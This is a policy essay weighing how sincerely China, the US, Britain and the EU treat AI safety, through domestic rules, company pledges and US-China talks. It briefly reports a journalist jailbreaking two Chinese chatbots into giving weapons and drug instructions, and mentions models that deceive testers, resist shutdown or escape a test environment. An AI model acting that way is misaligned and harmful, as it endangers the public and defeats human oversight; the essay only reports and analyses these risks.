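*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and Party documents. It found that the association is a coalition of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two research bodies under the industry ministry. The association appeared to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own, and its address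 and telephone number were Tsinghua's.

The association's website was only in English, and its name put "safety" before "development" in English but after it in Chinese. Singer and colleagues concluded that its main job was to represent China abroad, and that it showed few signs of taking on work at home, such as testing models. Some of its members did test models, but they had started before the association existed.

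The association was more active by July 2026, but its role had changed little. It organised a closed-door meeting in Shanghai for more than 70 Chinese and foreign participants, where researchers from member institutions presented safety benchmarks and a scheme for grading companies' safety practices. The Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a report from one of the Tsinghua hosts, still describes the association as a collaborative network and platform for dialogue, "representing China" to safety institutes elsewhere. In 2025, Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that WAICO, which was then a proposal and now exists alongside the association, would take over this role.

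In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Paul Triolo thinks foreigners have been wrong to look for a single Chinese AI safety institute. China tends to spread responsibility for important technologies, such as semiconductors, over many overlapping bodies. Triolo sees Shanghai and Beijing dividing the work on AI safety, with Shanghai building the testing tools and Beijing working out which risks to test for.

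That fairly answers anyone who takes the association's lack of paid staff as proof of indifference, but it doesn't explain why none of these bodies seems to have power over companies. Triolo considers the Shanghai AI Laboratory perhaps the country's most capable tester, yet finds little public evidence that it can legally require Alibaba or DeepSeek to show it a model before release, or that its findings automatically affect regulators' decisions. The laboratory also builds its own models, so it would be inspecting its competitors.

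CnAISDA is therefore weak evidence of the Chinese state's concern, because a government that only wanted a seat at international meetings would have built something very similar. It is better evidence of concern among the people in it. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner who helped build the association, told a conference in Shanghai in 2024 that if humans did nothing about AI, "we are going to be eliminated". Singer and colleagues think such experts are genuinely worried, and that the government backed them mainly because it wanted to take part in global discussions.

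### What Chinese companies promised

In December 2024, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and 14 other Chinese companies signed a set of AI safety commitments that came from an industry alliance guided by China's industry ministry. Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the commitments closely resembled pledges by companies elsewhere, and saw a surprising consensus between leading Chinese and American developers.

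The main international pledge dates from the Seoul summit of May 2024. Companies that signed it promised to publish a safety framework stating what level of risk would make them act. One Chinese company, Zhipu, signed at the time, and two more, 01.AI and MiniMax, signed later.

In a later AI Frontiers essay, *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, Singer and colleagues found that none of the three had fulfilled the Seoul commitments, though compliance was patchy in other countries too. They also noted that DeepSeek was missing from a second round of the domestic commitments in July 2025. Defenders of the companies reply that the second document was a plan for future work that nobody had yet been asked to sign, and that DeepSeek and others had just published accounts of how they were carrying out the first round. DeepSeek's absence therefore shows little. The published accounts don't settle whether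 the companies kept their commitments either, because the companies were assessing themselves.

Western companies have published more, but their commitments are not always strong. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all expanded their frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached. It still finds that the frameworks have "weak teeth", because some lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. The timing suggests that legal deadlines lead companies to put their commitments in writing. Chinese companies faced no such deadline for frontier risks, which are the risks of the most advanced models.

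The Shanghai AI Laboratory went further than the companies. In July 2025, with the Beijing safety organisation Concordia AI, it published a framework for managing frontier risks and test results for Chinese and foreign models. The tests covered risks including strategic deception, AI that does its own research, and help with biological and chemical weapons. The laboratory sorted models into green, yellow and red risk zones. It put none in red, but put most in yellow for their ability to persuade and manipulate people, and could not rule out yellow for biological and chemical risks.

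Singer and colleagues called this a significant step, though still well behind American and British work. The laboratory used Inspect, a free testing program from Britain's AI Security Institute, so outsiders can compare its methods with British ones. Since the Chinese state backs the laboratory, the project is also some evidence of what the state will pay for. However, the project placed no restrictions on anyone. In August 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, announced that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

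A company can also accept a real drawback without being told to. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Concordia AI reported in October 2026 as a curb on cyber offence. The removal also makes the model less useful to honest security testers, so it is better evidence of Moonshot's commitment to safety than a pledge would be. It would be evidence about the Chinese government only if the government had required it, and no public rule did.

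The line between company and state is blurred in China. Alvin Wang Graylin, who contributed to the report on the Shanghai conference, says that DeepSeek is now partly state-owned, and a ministry can tell companies privately what it wants. But if this influence makes the government responsible for Moonshot's restraint, it is also responsible for the promises that other companies failed to keep.

### Chinese rules that bind and rules that don't

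On 14 September 2026, TC260 published the third edition of a national framework, in which it warned about models that deceive their testers and resist shutdown. It did so under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, according to the official notice, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) already saw more concern in the 2025 edition about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models, alongside the Party's usual attention to content.

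TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says that developers and regulators should keep AI under human control and act promptly against risks to human survival. It also calls innovation the "first priority" (第一要务). Its list of safety risks includes a complaint that "certain countries" use technological monopolies and export controls to cut others off from chips and software. A company that can't buy chips does have a supply problem, but the complaint is a foreign ministry trade grievance included in a technical document about safety.

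Wen Yuheng, a law professor in Beijing, explained in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that the framework "is not mandatory" but that regulators may use it as a benchmark. Its drafters want companies to assess themselves, third parties to verify the results, and regulators to make spot checks. An official from the Cyberspace Administration's technical centre admitted that much of this is unfinished. 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) quotes him as saying that China urgently needs regular professional testing to find contaminated training data and back doors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of models' safeguards.

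China does have binding AI rules. Since 2023, companies have had to register chatbots and image generators before offering them to the public. Concordia AI counted 302 registered systems by the end of 2024 and compared the process to licensing. The registration tests deal with political content, discrimination and other domestic concerns. The rules also don't apply to models that a company doesn't offer to the public in China, so a laboratory could lose control of an unreleased model it never had to register.

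Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a newer binding regulation that forbids companies to offer minors virtual partners or family members. Companies lose customers because of it, and it may protect children. But a government could want it without worrying about the dangers that Xi raises abroad.

Governments may apply even binding rules unevenly. *Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on how AI treaties might fail, quotes Concordia AI's finding that Chinese regulators enforce AI rules in campaigns, which makes enforcement "selective and uneven".

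The lack of a frontier-risk rule is more revealing because China's government can already use its registration system to legally keep a chatbot off the market. It uses the system to check for political content, and could also use it to require tests of whether a chatbot can help with biological weapons, a danger that drafters removed from an earlier security standard.

This could change soon. TC260 has a new working group on AI safety, chaired by Zhou Bowen, who also directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory. At its first meeting, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance", according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. The group has 89 member organisations, including the Chinese branches of Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, and its 2026 agenda has two projects for mandatory standards, according to SESEC's *Overview of TC260 First Standards Week 2026* (2026). If either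 standard required Chinese developers to test for loss of control before release, it would be stronger evidence of the government's concern than Xi's speeches on the subject. If both dealt with content, that would be weak evidence against such concern.

### Is the concern real but secondary?

Singer and colleagues think Chinese concern about catastrophic risk is real but comes second to economic growth. The China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and politics, is more suspicious. Its *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warned that the Party's political goals limit what Chinese companies and scientists can do, whatever they believe. In a later essay for the group, Alex Colville argued that foreigners should judge Chinese promises against the safety failures that companies have not fixed.

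Colville used a trick that had worked on ChatGPT three years earlier to get instructions for making fentanyl, anthrax and explosives from two Chinese chatbots, DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. This took about five minutes, whereas Britain's institute had needed up to seven hours to break some of the models it tested. OpenAI closed Colville's accounts after one such prompt. Colville asked why China, which is so devoted to regulating AI, was behind on such a basic problem.

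Colville argues that China puts growth ahead of safety whenever the two conflict. China's cabinet wants AI to reach 70% of the economy and society by 2027, and provincial officials have often ignored environmental and safety rules to meet targets like that. Graylin's account of local government supports this. Regional leaders are judged on jobs, business growth, innovation and social stability, so a mayor gains little from delaying a local company's model. According to an expert commentary that Colville quotes, the 2025 edition of TC260's framework was meant to "gain international trust in safety and compliance" and help Chinese AI expand abroad. This is an unusually direct statement of a strategic motive, although a regulator who sincerely cares about safety might also say it to win over colleagues who care only about exports.

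One reply to Colville is that Chinese models were weaker than American ones when he tested them, and a model that can barely help with a weapon needs less protection. This was a reasonable excuse in 2025, but it becomes less convincing as the models improve. Another reply is that many Chinese models are open-weight, which makes misuse hard to prevent because users can remove the safeguards. But Colville tested DeepSeek's model on the company's own website, where DeepSeek controls the filters.

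Another reply is that Chinese laboratories lack the resources. Several people told Graylin that American chip controls make AI less safe, because a laboratory that is short of computing power will test less thoroughly. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but it may well be true. It can't explain everything, though, because publishing a safety framework, as the Seoul signatories promised to do, requires hardly any computing power.

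More basically, Colville's test measures companies rather than the state. American chatbots resisted the trick better even though the US government regulates them very little, so OpenAI's safeguards don't show that the government cares about safety. Likewise, DeepSeek's weak safeguards may just mean that the company is bad at building them. They count against the Chinese government only to the extent that it knew about the failures and could have demanded fixes but didn't. Its control over political content suggests that it had the power to do so.

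Graylin and Triolo attended the same conference in July 2026 and came away with different impressions. Graylin heard from people close to the regulators that "safety" means security and control of information, and found that laboratories treat it as compliance. Loss of control was largely absent from their priorities. Triolo saw a major change since 2025 and thought foreigners should now take China's safety community seriously. They may both be right, since Graylin describes regulators and commercial laboratories, while Triolo writes mostly about research institutions. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank accepts that very advanced AI could escape control, but ranks this risk as a medium-to-low priority because it considers it unlikely to happen soon.

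Colville and the Carnegie researchers disagree less than they seem to, because both expect economic growth to take priority over safety. Colville shows that official concern is too weak to override other goals, but a weak concern can still be sincere. The domestic record shows that Chinese leaders ask the world to treat runaway AI as an urgent danger while treating it at home as a subject for study. The experts' concern looks real, but the evidence about the leaders fits a mild, sincere concern about as well as it fits a wish to look responsible.

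### The United States

In June 2025, the Trump administration's Commerce Department renamed the US AI safety institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) but kept many of its functions. By December, the international network of such institutes had also dropped "safety" from its name, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026). The US government kept its testers, but Trump had already revoked Biden's reporting order, which had imposed the main federal duty on frontier developers.

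Then in June 2026, the administration issued an executive order that set up a process for reviewing advanced models through classified evaluations, which concentrate on cyber risks, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. At the time, Anthropic's Mythos model had intensified an American debate over how to control the release of the most capable models. The process is voluntary, so a developer can decline a review and release its model anyway. Control over the process is also contested among CAISI, the National Security Agency, the Energy Department and several other bodies, which all have a part in testing. None clearly has the final say on evaluations or releases.

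In both China and the United States, the people who know how to test AI models mostly lack the authority to stop one, although the Chinese government talks much more than the US government about the need for controls.

The order shows that American officials take some dangers of AI seriously even though Trump mocks the people who warn about them. But it is weak evidence that they care about anyone outside the United States. An intelligence agency would want to know which systems a new model can break into, whether it hoped to prevent attacks or to carry them out. And because the results are secret, other governments can't use them to protect themselves or to check how the Americans behave.

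The United States can consistently review models at home while rejecting global rules, because American officials object to foreigners deciding what American companies may build, and a voluntary review by their own agencies leaves that decision at home. Their advice to other countries is harder to defend. The US government can review new models without a law because the developers are American and want good relations with Washington. Brazil and Kenya have no such influence over the developers and may need regulation to learn the same things. When American officials ask those countries to leave AI unregulated, they are recommending a policy that has much smaller drawbacks for the United States than for the countries that would follow it.

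Some American developers do have binding duties, but these come from the states. A 2025 California law requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The Trump administration deserves no credit for these duties, since the president has tried to stop states from regulating AI.

### Britain and the European Union

The main cost Britain accepts for its concern about AI safety is public spending. Singer and colleagues report that the AI Security Institute has a budget of £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. That is a small sum for a rich country, but it has paid for one of the best testing teams in any government. Comparing this budget with CnAISDA's missing budget makes China look worse than it should, because the Chinese state also funds testing at the Shanghai AI Laboratory and elsewhere.

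The institute mostly tests models from other countries, and developers give it access voluntarily. Its work brings Britain prestige and early knowledge of American technology, so a government acting for strategic reasons might fund it too. Strategic reasons are less able to explain why Britain gives away Inspect, its testing tool, since even Chinese laboratories benefit, although the tool's wide use also gives Britain some influence over how others test models. The British government has been slower to regulate companies. It promised in 2024 to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models but has still not passed such a law.

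The EU has gone furthest in binding companies. Under the AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks, protect their models against theft, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. These duties took effect in August 2025. The European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

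Most of the companies that can build such models are American, so Europeans can support strict rules without giving up much. There is some evidence that this influences their positions. In 2023, while the EU was negotiating the Act, France, Germany and Italy argued for lighter treatment of general-purpose models. France had a promising developer of its own, Mistral, and Germany had Aleph Alpha.

The Act's timetable also fits the view that the EU regulates mainly at foreigners' expense. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone the duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Those duties fall heavily on European employers, banks and manufacturers. The Commission did not propose to postpone the risk duties on the most capable models, which fall mainly on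 American companies. But it also had a practical reason to postpone the high-risk duties, because the technical standards that companies needed to comply with them were late.

Almost none of these domestic rules apply to the armed forces. The EU's AI Act excludes military and national security uses, and China's registration rules cover only services to the public. China's government urges other countries to be careful with military AI, but it and the other major powers keep mostly secret what they forbid their own forces to do. Outsiders therefore can't compare a government's advice with the limits it accepts itself in the area where it would probably give up the most by showing restraint.

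### Advice abroad and duties at home

| Government | Recommendation abroad | Matching duty at home | Who pays | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Testing by level of risk, early warning, and human control of AI at all times | Framework 3.0 and company pledges on frontier risks; registration of public chatbots, mainly to control content | State-backed laboratories for research; companies for compliance | Framework and pledges: no. Registration: yes, but not for frontier risks |
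| United States | Light regulation and no new oversight bodies | Classified federal reviews of advanced models, mainly for cyber risks | Federal agencies, and developers that take part | No, though some states have binding laws |
| Britain | A single set of global principles and standards | Model testing by the AI Security Institute | Taxpayers | No |
| European Union | Regulation, and support for the UN's scientific panel | Risk assessment, security and incident reporting for the most capable models | Developers, most of them American | Yes, except for military and national security uses |

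## What US-China negotiations reveal

A government can write a speech, and usually a law, without any other government's consent. In a negotiation, it has to show some of its priorities because the other side wants something different. Those priorities can be seen in whom it sends, what it asks for in return, what, if anything, it refuses to trade, and whether it later keeps its promises. A strategic government can still fake concern, but it has to fool negotiators whose job includes questioning its motives.

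The United States and China have published no transcripts of their AI talks, so the public record consists of readouts, press remarks and leaks. Much of what outsiders know about the 2026 talks comes from Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, who led the American side and wanted the talks to look successful. Chinese officials have said far less.

### Geneva, May 2024

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Biden and Xi agreed to them. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) lists both delegations. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical technology, led the American team, which included Commerce Department officials. The Chinese team came from the foreign, science and industry ministries, the state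 economic planner, the Cyberspace Administration and the Party's foreign affairs office. Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led it, according to the Chinese readout that Geopolitechs translated.

In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution essay, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue that the two delegations were mismatched. They say the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese sent political and diplomatic officials, so the discussion veered into politics and trade. The list of delegations only partly supports this account, because China's team included the agency that registers chatbots, and the two American leaders worked on security and foreign policy. Asia Society blames both governments for relying on generalists who lacked the technical capacity to judge advanced models and had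 no authority over them.

China's choice of Yang is more informative because his department manages relations with the United States, whereas other officials usually handle negotiations on AI governance. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* infers that China saw the talks largely as a way to steady the relationship, much as it had seen earlier climate talks.

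China almost certainly brought up export controls in the talks. Its officials rebuked the Americans over "restrictions and pressure" on AI, according to PBS's *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China*, and Geopolitechs reads that phrase as including controls on AI chips, the most important restrictions at the time. The Americans complained about misuse of AI, including by China. Although China objected to the restrictions, none of these accounts describes it offering safety measures in exchange for chips.

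The Geneva meeting produced no joint statement and no project. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the outcomes modest. Some Americans complained privately that the Chinese had not engaged with the risks of advanced models. In November 2024, the US government gathered the world's AI safety institutes in San Francisco without inviting China. The Singaporean research school RSIS (2024) had warned within a week of the meeting that a second Trump administration might suspend the talks.

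### The nuclear statement and the blacklist

In November 2024, at a summit in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. In mid-2026, Asia Society called this the only concrete understanding on AI the two countries had reached.

The statement required very little of either side. The United States had made the same commitment on its own in 2022, so only China's agreement was new. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither country made its restraint depend on the other's. The two governments negotiated when and where to announce the policy, and each would probably have followed it anyway. Downs and colleagues measure a treaty's depth by how much it changes its members' conduct, and by that measure the statement was extremely shallow.

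The statement still weakens the view that China discusses AI risk only to get chips, because China got no chips in return. Biden had two months left in office and could not have promised lasting relief from the chip controls, which his government tightened again in early December. China also agreed to the statement despite a continuing dispute over American arms sales to Taiwan, which had led it to halt separate talks on nuclear arms control that July. Xi may have feared an accidental nuclear war, or he may have wanted a dignified last meeting with Biden and a good start with the next president, and the statement doesn't show which.

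The official talks then lapsed. A former official quoted in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) had urged Trump's incoming team to continue them but found the team "just far more laissez-faire" and not very interested.

In March 2025 the Commerce Department also put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on its Entity List, which means exporters need a licence to send it American goods, software or unpublished technology. The department accused the academy of seeking American technology for China's military modernisation, which the academy denied. A year earlier, the academy had helped host a meeting where Chinese and Western scientists proposed red lines for AI, such as a ban on systems that copy themselves without permission. It also belongs to CnAISDA, the association that represents China to foreign safety institutes.

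The listing still allows conversation and the sharing of published research. But an American might need a licence to give the academy an unpublished testing tool, and cautious universities and companies tend to avoid listed organisations entirely. So the listing probably discouraged joint testing more than conferences. A government that sincerely feared Chinese military AI could have made the same decision, but the decision does show that in early 2025 American officials would accept some damage to safety contacts to get tighter export controls.

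### How Mythos revived the talks

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown weaknesses in software and that it would not release the model to the public. It gave selected organisations access so they could repair their systems. By July about 150 organisations in 15 countries had joined, but none of the organisations was Chinese. MacCarthy and Schonander report that Anthropic's chief executive turned down a Chinese think tank that asked for access.

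Seventeen days after the Mythos announcement, an American Treasury official said that AI would be on the agenda when Trump visited Xi in May, according to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*. American officials then told reporters that they were exploring an emergency channel. Trump's administration had shown little interest in such talks for over a year, and neither its chip policy nor its voters had changed much that April. Mythos is therefore the obvious explanation, though the timing is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because the summit was only weeks away and officials like to have something to announce at one.

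The two governments probably feared different things. Bessent wanted to stop "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminal hackers, from getting hold of powerful models. The governments can discuss that danger easily because neither has to accuse the other. China's worry was partly about the United States. Lizzi C. Lee, a contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, says that Chinese officials first treated Mythos as hype or as a pretext for denying them access, and later worried that American firms would have such tools while Chinese telephone networks and infrastructure stayed exposed. That fear can be sincere, but a government that has it wants protection from its rival as well as cooperation.

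American interest may also have been partly competitive. Geopolitechs reasons that if the United States reviewed models like Mythos before release, its companies would slow down while Chinese companies caught up, so American officials would want China to adopt similar reviews. They would also have a safety reason, because restricting access to American models does little good if criminals can get equivalent ones from China.

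At the May summit in Beijing, Trump told Fox News that it was hard to agree on guardrails with a competitor, then said "we want to have some guardrails". On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson announced that the two presidents had agreed to start an official dialogue on AI. The White House made no matching announcement, and Bessent's television interviews were the main public source for the American side's agreement.

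Paul Triolo, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, thinks Washington should at least consider offering China defensive use of Mythos, but he also says, as quoted by MacCarthy and Schonander, that such access is now "politically radioactive". As of July, the US government allowed only approved American users to use the most capable version. American officials were therefore willing to discuss a shared danger with China but not to share the best tool against it, perhaps because a tool that finds weaknesses also helps attackers.

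### Manhattan and Washington, September 2026

On 20 September, Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang in New York. Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Greer said the talks excluded export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, the issue China has most consistently wanted to reopen.

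The four men were all economic or trade officials. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), from the state-run China Daily, described the exchanges as part of "consultations on economic and trade issues". On its face, this suggests that AI safety had become an item in a trade deal. But Bessent was also the official who had the president's confidence and existing contacts with the Chinese, and a truly alarmed government might well send such a person instead of an expert without influence.

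Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told ThePrint that the Chinese side, too, had concerns, and had questioned whether the United States regulated its most advanced models enough. The question is a reasonable one to ask the country that built Mythos, but a competitor that wanted to slow American companies down would also have reason to ask it.

After the Manhattan meeting, Li called the talks "not bad" but did not say whether China accepted the alert proposal. Six days later, both governments announced a dialogue and an incident channel, though they described them differently, as discussed earlier. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

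China accepted the channel after the Americans had publicly refused to discuss chips. This is the closest thing in the record to an experiment, because the refusal ruled out one of the largest gains China could have sought. Suppose, using invented figures, that 80% of governments that wanted the channel for its own sake would have accepted it on those terms, compared with 40% of governments that mainly wanted chips. An analyst who was initially 50% confident that China wanted the channel for its own sake should then be about 67% confident.

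The second figure is as high as 40% because the channel requires little of China, which had other reasons to please Trump. Xi was on a state visit, tariffs were under discussion, and a Chinese negotiator could hope to bring up chips again later. According to Xinhua, the foreign ministry said on 28 September that China was willing to continue the dialogue, which it described as part of building a stable relationship with the United States.

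### Did the November round take place?

The White House had said the dialogue would next meet by November. On 10 November, Bessent told an audience in New York that the coming summit in Shenzhen would "advance" the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

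Some reports implied that the talks had already begun. The Russian state agency Sputnik ran a headline saying the two countries were launching a new round of AI dialogue, but its article only quoted Bessent's speech, which said that work on one was under way. The Straits Times' automated summary referred to "a new Shenzhen dialogue", though the article described a summit that would move an existing dialogue forward. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as yet to come.

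Neither government appears to have announced a separate session by early December. Bessent would presumably have led the American side. Before the talks were arranged, there was a rumour that China might send Cai Qi, a member of the Party's top leadership, but China has not publicly named anyone. Most likely, the presidents' conversation on 19 November replaced the session or officials postponed it, though they may have met without announcing it. If they postponed it, that is a small failure to follow through, and outsiders cannot tell which side was responsible.

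### Shenzhen

Outsiders have three accounts of what the presidents said in Shenzhen about AI. Xinhua devoted one sentence to the subject, reporting Xi's call for coordination on safety risks and human control. It reported no agreement on AI and did not mention the incident channel.

Trump told NBC that he and Xi both thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He added that they "didn't get into the definition".

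Bessent's account, in AsiaOne, was the most ambitious. He gave two versions of the presidents' agreement in one sentence, first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". The first version would seem to rule out a small drone that picks its own targets, while the second might allow it. As far as the public knows, Bessent's statement is the only evidence of the agreement.

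If China wanted to look responsible, its silence on the military agreement is puzzling, since it would surely have advertised such a promise. Perhaps Xi said something vaguer than Bessent remembered, or China's armed forces did not want a public commitment. Chinese officials may also have thought Xi's phrase about human control already covered the point.

Three days before the presidents met, the Commerce Department tightened the chip rules again, in ways that also affect access for third countries. Asked that day about a new American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson criticised "closed and exclusive small circles" but said that China and the United States were still in touch about the summit, China News Service reported. China did not cancel the meeting or withdraw from the AI dialogue. In July 2024, by contrast, it had stopped arms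 control talks because of a dispute over Taiwan.

### What the channel still lacks

The governments have published almost nothing about how the incident channel would work. Berkowitz noted in September that it was unclear what would count as an incident or what each side would tell the other. EconoTimes noted in November that it was also unclear who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert.

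These details determine how useful the channel would be. Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes its test environment and gets into a Chinese bank's computers. If the threshold is a national security event, American officials might decide the case doesn't meet it, or the company might not tell them in time. If the channel is a telephone in the Treasury Department, whoever answers will need to find somebody who understands the model. A warning would also reveal what the model can do, which gives each government a reason to delay.

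The United States has suitable experts, but their position is insecure. Asia Society reports that in April 2026 the White House pushed out the new head of CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, after four days because he had previously worked at Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told the centre to pause publishing its evaluations. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency has run secret tests of Anthropic's models since 2024 to see whether they could help someone make a nuclear or radiological weapon. Asia Society thinks that biological, radiological and nuclear dangers may be the easiest place to start exchanges with China. Cyberattacks are more urgent but more awkward to discuss, because each country's spies carry them out against the other.

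A channel can also go unused. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need a habit of talking before an emergency. Outsiders will learn more about a government's motives from the first time it reports an embarrassing failure of its own than from the announcement of the channel. They may never hear of such a report, though, because a useful warning would probably stay secret.

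### Fear, bargaining or display

A fear of accidents in both governments would explain why the American government changed its mind after Mythos and why the agenda was limited to alerts, testing and keeping models from criminals. The strongest evidence for this fear is the American alert proposal, which went against Trump's public dismissals of AI risk. He said that working with Xi on governing AI would hurt American companies, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*. The administration had also kept chips out of the talks, so concern among some of its officials explains the proposal better than bargaining or display does. But Bessent may also have wanted a result for the summit.

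The bargaining explanation fits the Geneva meeting best, where Chinese officials used talks about safety to protest against restrictions. It fits less well with China's response when the Americans offered chips. In 2026 the US government was willing to license sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip though not the best, but the Chinese government held up the purchases. Lee says that Chinese officials were arguing over whether buying the chips would deepen dependence on the United States. In November Bessent still described a "paucity of orders".

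China's refusal of the H200 is evidence that it did not discuss AI safety mainly to obtain chips, since it could have bought these. The refusal is hardly any evidence against a broader wish for economic relief. China may instead want the machines to make its own chips, or an end to the principle that Washington can cut it off. It may also want calm relations with the United States. The two countries were negotiating tariffs on about $30 billion of goods in each direction throughout the autumn, and the AI talks helped keep relations friendly.

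Display explains some details that fear and a wish for chips can't, such as why a government would insist on calling AI "super intelligence". Governments also need achievements to show from summits. In Shenzhen, Bessent couldn't point to any specific result on trade, which probably made the AI agreement more useful to him.

A wish to impress developing countries is a weaker explanation for why China talks to the United States at all. Geopolitechs reports that some analysts see the talks as a risk for China, because a private arrangement between two great powers is hard to reconcile with its claim to speak for the Global South through the UN. China could have avoided that risk by refusing the talks, but its spokespeople accept them while repeating that the UN should have the central role.

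Most of the other facts fit at least two explanations. China's announcement of the dialogue in May could show enthusiasm for safety or a desire to be treated as an equal. Sending trade officials could reflect an intent to bargain or a wish to get the president's attention. The US refusal to discuss chips is as ambiguous as the chip controls.

### The unofficial talks and the sceptics

Since 2019, Brookings and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), founded by the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and security. Participants in such meetings can propose ideas that governments can later disown.

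Recent proposals from Chinese and American experts are modest. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026), deputy director of Tsinghua's CISS, finds it remarkable that the two leading AI powers went more than two years without official talks. A CISS text warns that each side could mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation, and that AI might help small groups make biological weapons. According to AI Safety in China, one Tsinghua expert considers a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and favours narrower work such as exchanges on testing, simulated accident exercises, and agreement on terms. On the American side, MacCarthy and Schonander want regular meetings between technical experts but no binding treaty.

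Geopolitechs, whose author takes part in some unofficial exchanges, describes less agreement between the two sides. Chinese participants mostly talked about chip restrictions, content rules, registration and copyright, while Americans talked about models that deceive people or escape control. If that is typical, Chinese experts worry much less about runaway AI in private than Xi does in public, which is mild evidence that his warnings are partly for show. However, this is one person's impression, and Tsinghua's experts evidently do worry about accidents.

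Some Chinese participants say the United States seeks guardrails when its technological lead is small and applies pressure when its lead is large. The record on AI doesn't fit this pattern very well. Biden's government sought talks in 2023, when the American lead looked large, and Trump's government ignored them in 2025, as the lead was shrinking. The pattern fits 2026 better, because Chinese models were then roughly seven or eight months behind, according to estimates cited by Geopolitechs.

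These participants also worry that joint testing could become a form of spying, but an inspector who sees only a model's answers can't verify much. And they doubt that an American promise would survive the next election.

American sceptics have similar doubts about China. They can point to Xi's promise to Obama in 2015 that China would not steal commercial secrets by hacking. American officials later accused China of breaking that promise. An alert system doesn't restrain hackers, and Bessent himself says people are using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks. His preferred defence is for American laboratories to stay ahead.

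A sceptic about China can still support the talks. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official whose views MacCarthy and Schonander describe, wants tighter chip controls to keep the American lead as large as possible, but he also wants a dialogue confined to safety. He hopes the dialogue will eventually put some limits on Chinese AI and modest ones on American AI. Chinese officials could fairly ask why they should accept more of the limits while the United States works to hold them back.

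### Does linking issues show insincerity?

China could make safety talks depend on chip sales and still care about safety, though many Americans would conclude otherwise. Governments often link issues because a deal that is unattractive on one subject may become attractive when it includes another. A negotiator who sincerely wants a safety agreement will still ask for something in return if they see that the other side wants it too. Similarly, a nurses' union may care a great deal about patients and still ask for higher pay in exchange for longer shifts.

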